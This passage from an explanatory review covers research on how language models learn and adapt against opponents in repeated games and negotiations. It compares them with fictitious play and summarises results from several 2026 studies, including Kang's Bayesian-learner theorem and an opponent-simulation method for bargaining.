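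Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against these fixed-rule programs, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate, while GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. Neither the models nor the people beat the most complex program. Wang and colleagues contrast these results with a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people.

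Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. The best simple programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move had followed each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 used a larger table of the same kind. They treat these programs as hypotheses, because a program can predict a model's choices without working the way the model does.

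A learner that counts sequences would respond to repetition very differently from fictitious play. In the stag hunt, after the leader has played hare ten times, fictitious play needs to see 30 stags before it switches to stag. A learner that counts only what has followed the leader's latest action would switch after two stags, because stag has then followed stag every time. If the leader later played a single hare, this learner would hunt hare for one round and return to stag after the leader's next stag.

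A learner that counts sequences would also partly disrupt the leader's cycle of one U and five D's in the two-row game. It would learn that D always follows U, and play R in the round after a U. After a D, it would expect U 20 percent of the time and play B. The leader would then average 12.83 instead of 14.17.

All the programs Wang and colleagues found, for both people and models, predict the opponent without accounting for the possibility that the opponent is predicting them. On this evidence, the stronger models learn better than fictitious play does, but they still adapt to the opponent's play without trying to influence it.

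### Opponents that adapt

Other studies test strategic skill without testing repetition. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee who can work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decided whether to inspect. The program was designed to anticipate what the employee expected, so repeating an action was a poor plan. Fictitious play fitted people's choices less well than influence play, a model in which a player also considers how its own actions change the opponent's expectations.

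GPT-5 earned about as much as people over 150 rounds, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned less. These three did much better when they were first prompted to predict the employer's action and the choice then followed from that prediction. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 per round, which matched people's average.

Better predictions can't explain all of that improvement. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less than half the time. Groups that switched actions more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

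Newer models can still be predictable themselves. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gave models a randomizing device in a version of matching pennies. An opponent who knew the average behaviour of Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 or Nemotron could have earned about 4 to 14 percent more against that model than in equilibrium. For Haiku and Luna, the estimated gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Agents as Bayesian learners

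Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic about how models learn. Each of Kang's agents uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the opponent's whole strategy, instead of estimating a fixed mixture of actions. A strategy specifies an action for every possible history.

The main theorem, 5.3, concerns games that go on forever. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is some round after which play always stays within ε of an ε-equilibrium of the remaining game. (In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.) The theorem needs three conditions:

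- **The agents learn to predict play.** This holds if their initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen.
- **They eventually reply well.** From some round on, each agent's plan must be nearly the best one given its beliefs.
- **The game is suitable.** At least one player must be able to announce a single action and still earn as much as it could secure against opponents trying to hold its payoff down. This excludes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

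Kang argues that a language model behaves more as if it picked one possible opponent strategy at random, according to its beliefs, and replied to that than as if it calculated an exact best reply to its full beliefs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two such picks would differ. If an agent gives one strategy 90 percent and another 10 percent, the loss is at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss disappears as the agent becomes sure of the opponent's strategy, or of a group of strategies that all call for the same reply. This result assumes that the agent picks from a finite list of strategies that includes the true one.

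Repetition would affect such an agent through its list of candidate strategies. The lists in Kang's experiments contain only deterministic strategies, so one unexpected action eliminates a candidate. Like the Bayesian opponents in the reputation models, the agent would drop "always stag" after a single hare. If no strategy on the list predicts continued stags, no number of stags will convince the agent to expect more.

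Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each of five games 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time. Kang compared the plain model, with its reasoning switched off, with two other methods. In one, the model predicted the next action and then replied. In the other, the model named the opponent's likely strategy, and a separate procedure simulated possible replies and chose the best. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched any equilibrium, or a particular cooperative pattern described in the prompt.

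| Method | Any equilibrium | Cooperative pattern | Cooperative pattern, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then reply | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Name a strategy, then simulate | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is a lenient test, since two players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma count as a success. The second column shows the limits of predicting one action at a time. Cooperation in these games depends on what the other player will do later, and neither of the first two methods plans that far ahead.

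### Do the two accounts conflict?

Kang's theorem is compatible with Sobotka and colleagues' measurements. Kang proves what follows if agents learn to predict play and eventually reply well. Sobotka and colleagues test whether models do these things, and their three open models fell far short of replying well. The records were also too short to refute a claim about what happens eventually, though updates that become less accurate over time are some evidence against it.

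The main disagreement is about whether models meet the conditions without help. Kang cites research in which language models learn from examples roughly as Bayes' rule requires, mostly in settings that don't change. But Sobotka and colleagues found that models' updates got worse even when the opponent never changed and the prompt described both possible types.

Kang's experiments don't settle whether AI agents respond to repetition in this way, because in the successful method the model doesn't choose the action, which is the step where the open models failed. The prompt also told the agents to expect the cooperative strategy, so Kang interprets the result as showing that agents can carry out a cooperative plan when they already have favorable beliefs. The plain model never followed that plan when it knew the payoffs, which is consistent with Sobotka and colleagues' findings.

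### Fictitious play with sentences

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to negotiation. Its method is based on smooth fictitious play, a version of fictitious play with some randomness in the reply. In one of its two games, a seller whose costs are 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. In the other, two agents trade resources, and each has plenty of the resource it values less.

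Past experience alone didn't help much. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times and could see the full record, their average rewards were mostly about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

Ordinary fictitious play can't solve this problem. An opponent hardly ever sends exactly the same message twice, so almost every count would be 0 or 1. There are also far too many possible messages to compare them all and find the best reply. Liu and colleagues replace the two steps as follows:

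1. A second language model reads the past negotiations, summarizes the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. When it is unsure how the opponent would respond, it assumes a response that favors the learner.
2. The learner thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message, then sends the one with the best simulated result.

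The table shows the gain over the plain model against an opponent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Trading, moving first | Trading, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.02 ± 1.51 | 2.80 ± 2.06 | 30.65 ± 6.34 | 1.92 ± 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 10.04 ± 2.03 | 18.54 ± 2.46 | 8.95 ± 6.23 | 29.65 ± 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.80 ± 1.68 | 14.74 ± 3.13 | 13.27 ± 4.84 | 6.08 ± 5.83 |

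The buyer and seller figures are probably percentages of the 20 points at stake, since Liu and colleagues scale rewards that way elsewhere. Their method had the highest average in 11 of the 12 cases, though its lead over the next-best method was sometimes tiny. Letting the model think for longer was less reliable, raising Claude's reward as a buyer by 2.02 but lowering it as a seller by 1.47.

The simulated opponent also became more accurate as the record grew, so the method learns from experience. But like fictitious play, it assumes the opponent's average behaviour will continue. Liu and colleagues add no noise to the replies because they found that the model's own randomness was enough in practice. The no-regret guarantee of smooth fictitious play therefore doesn't carry over. They tested the method against adaptive opponents, including some built with other learning techniques, but not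 against one that builds up an expectation in order to break it.
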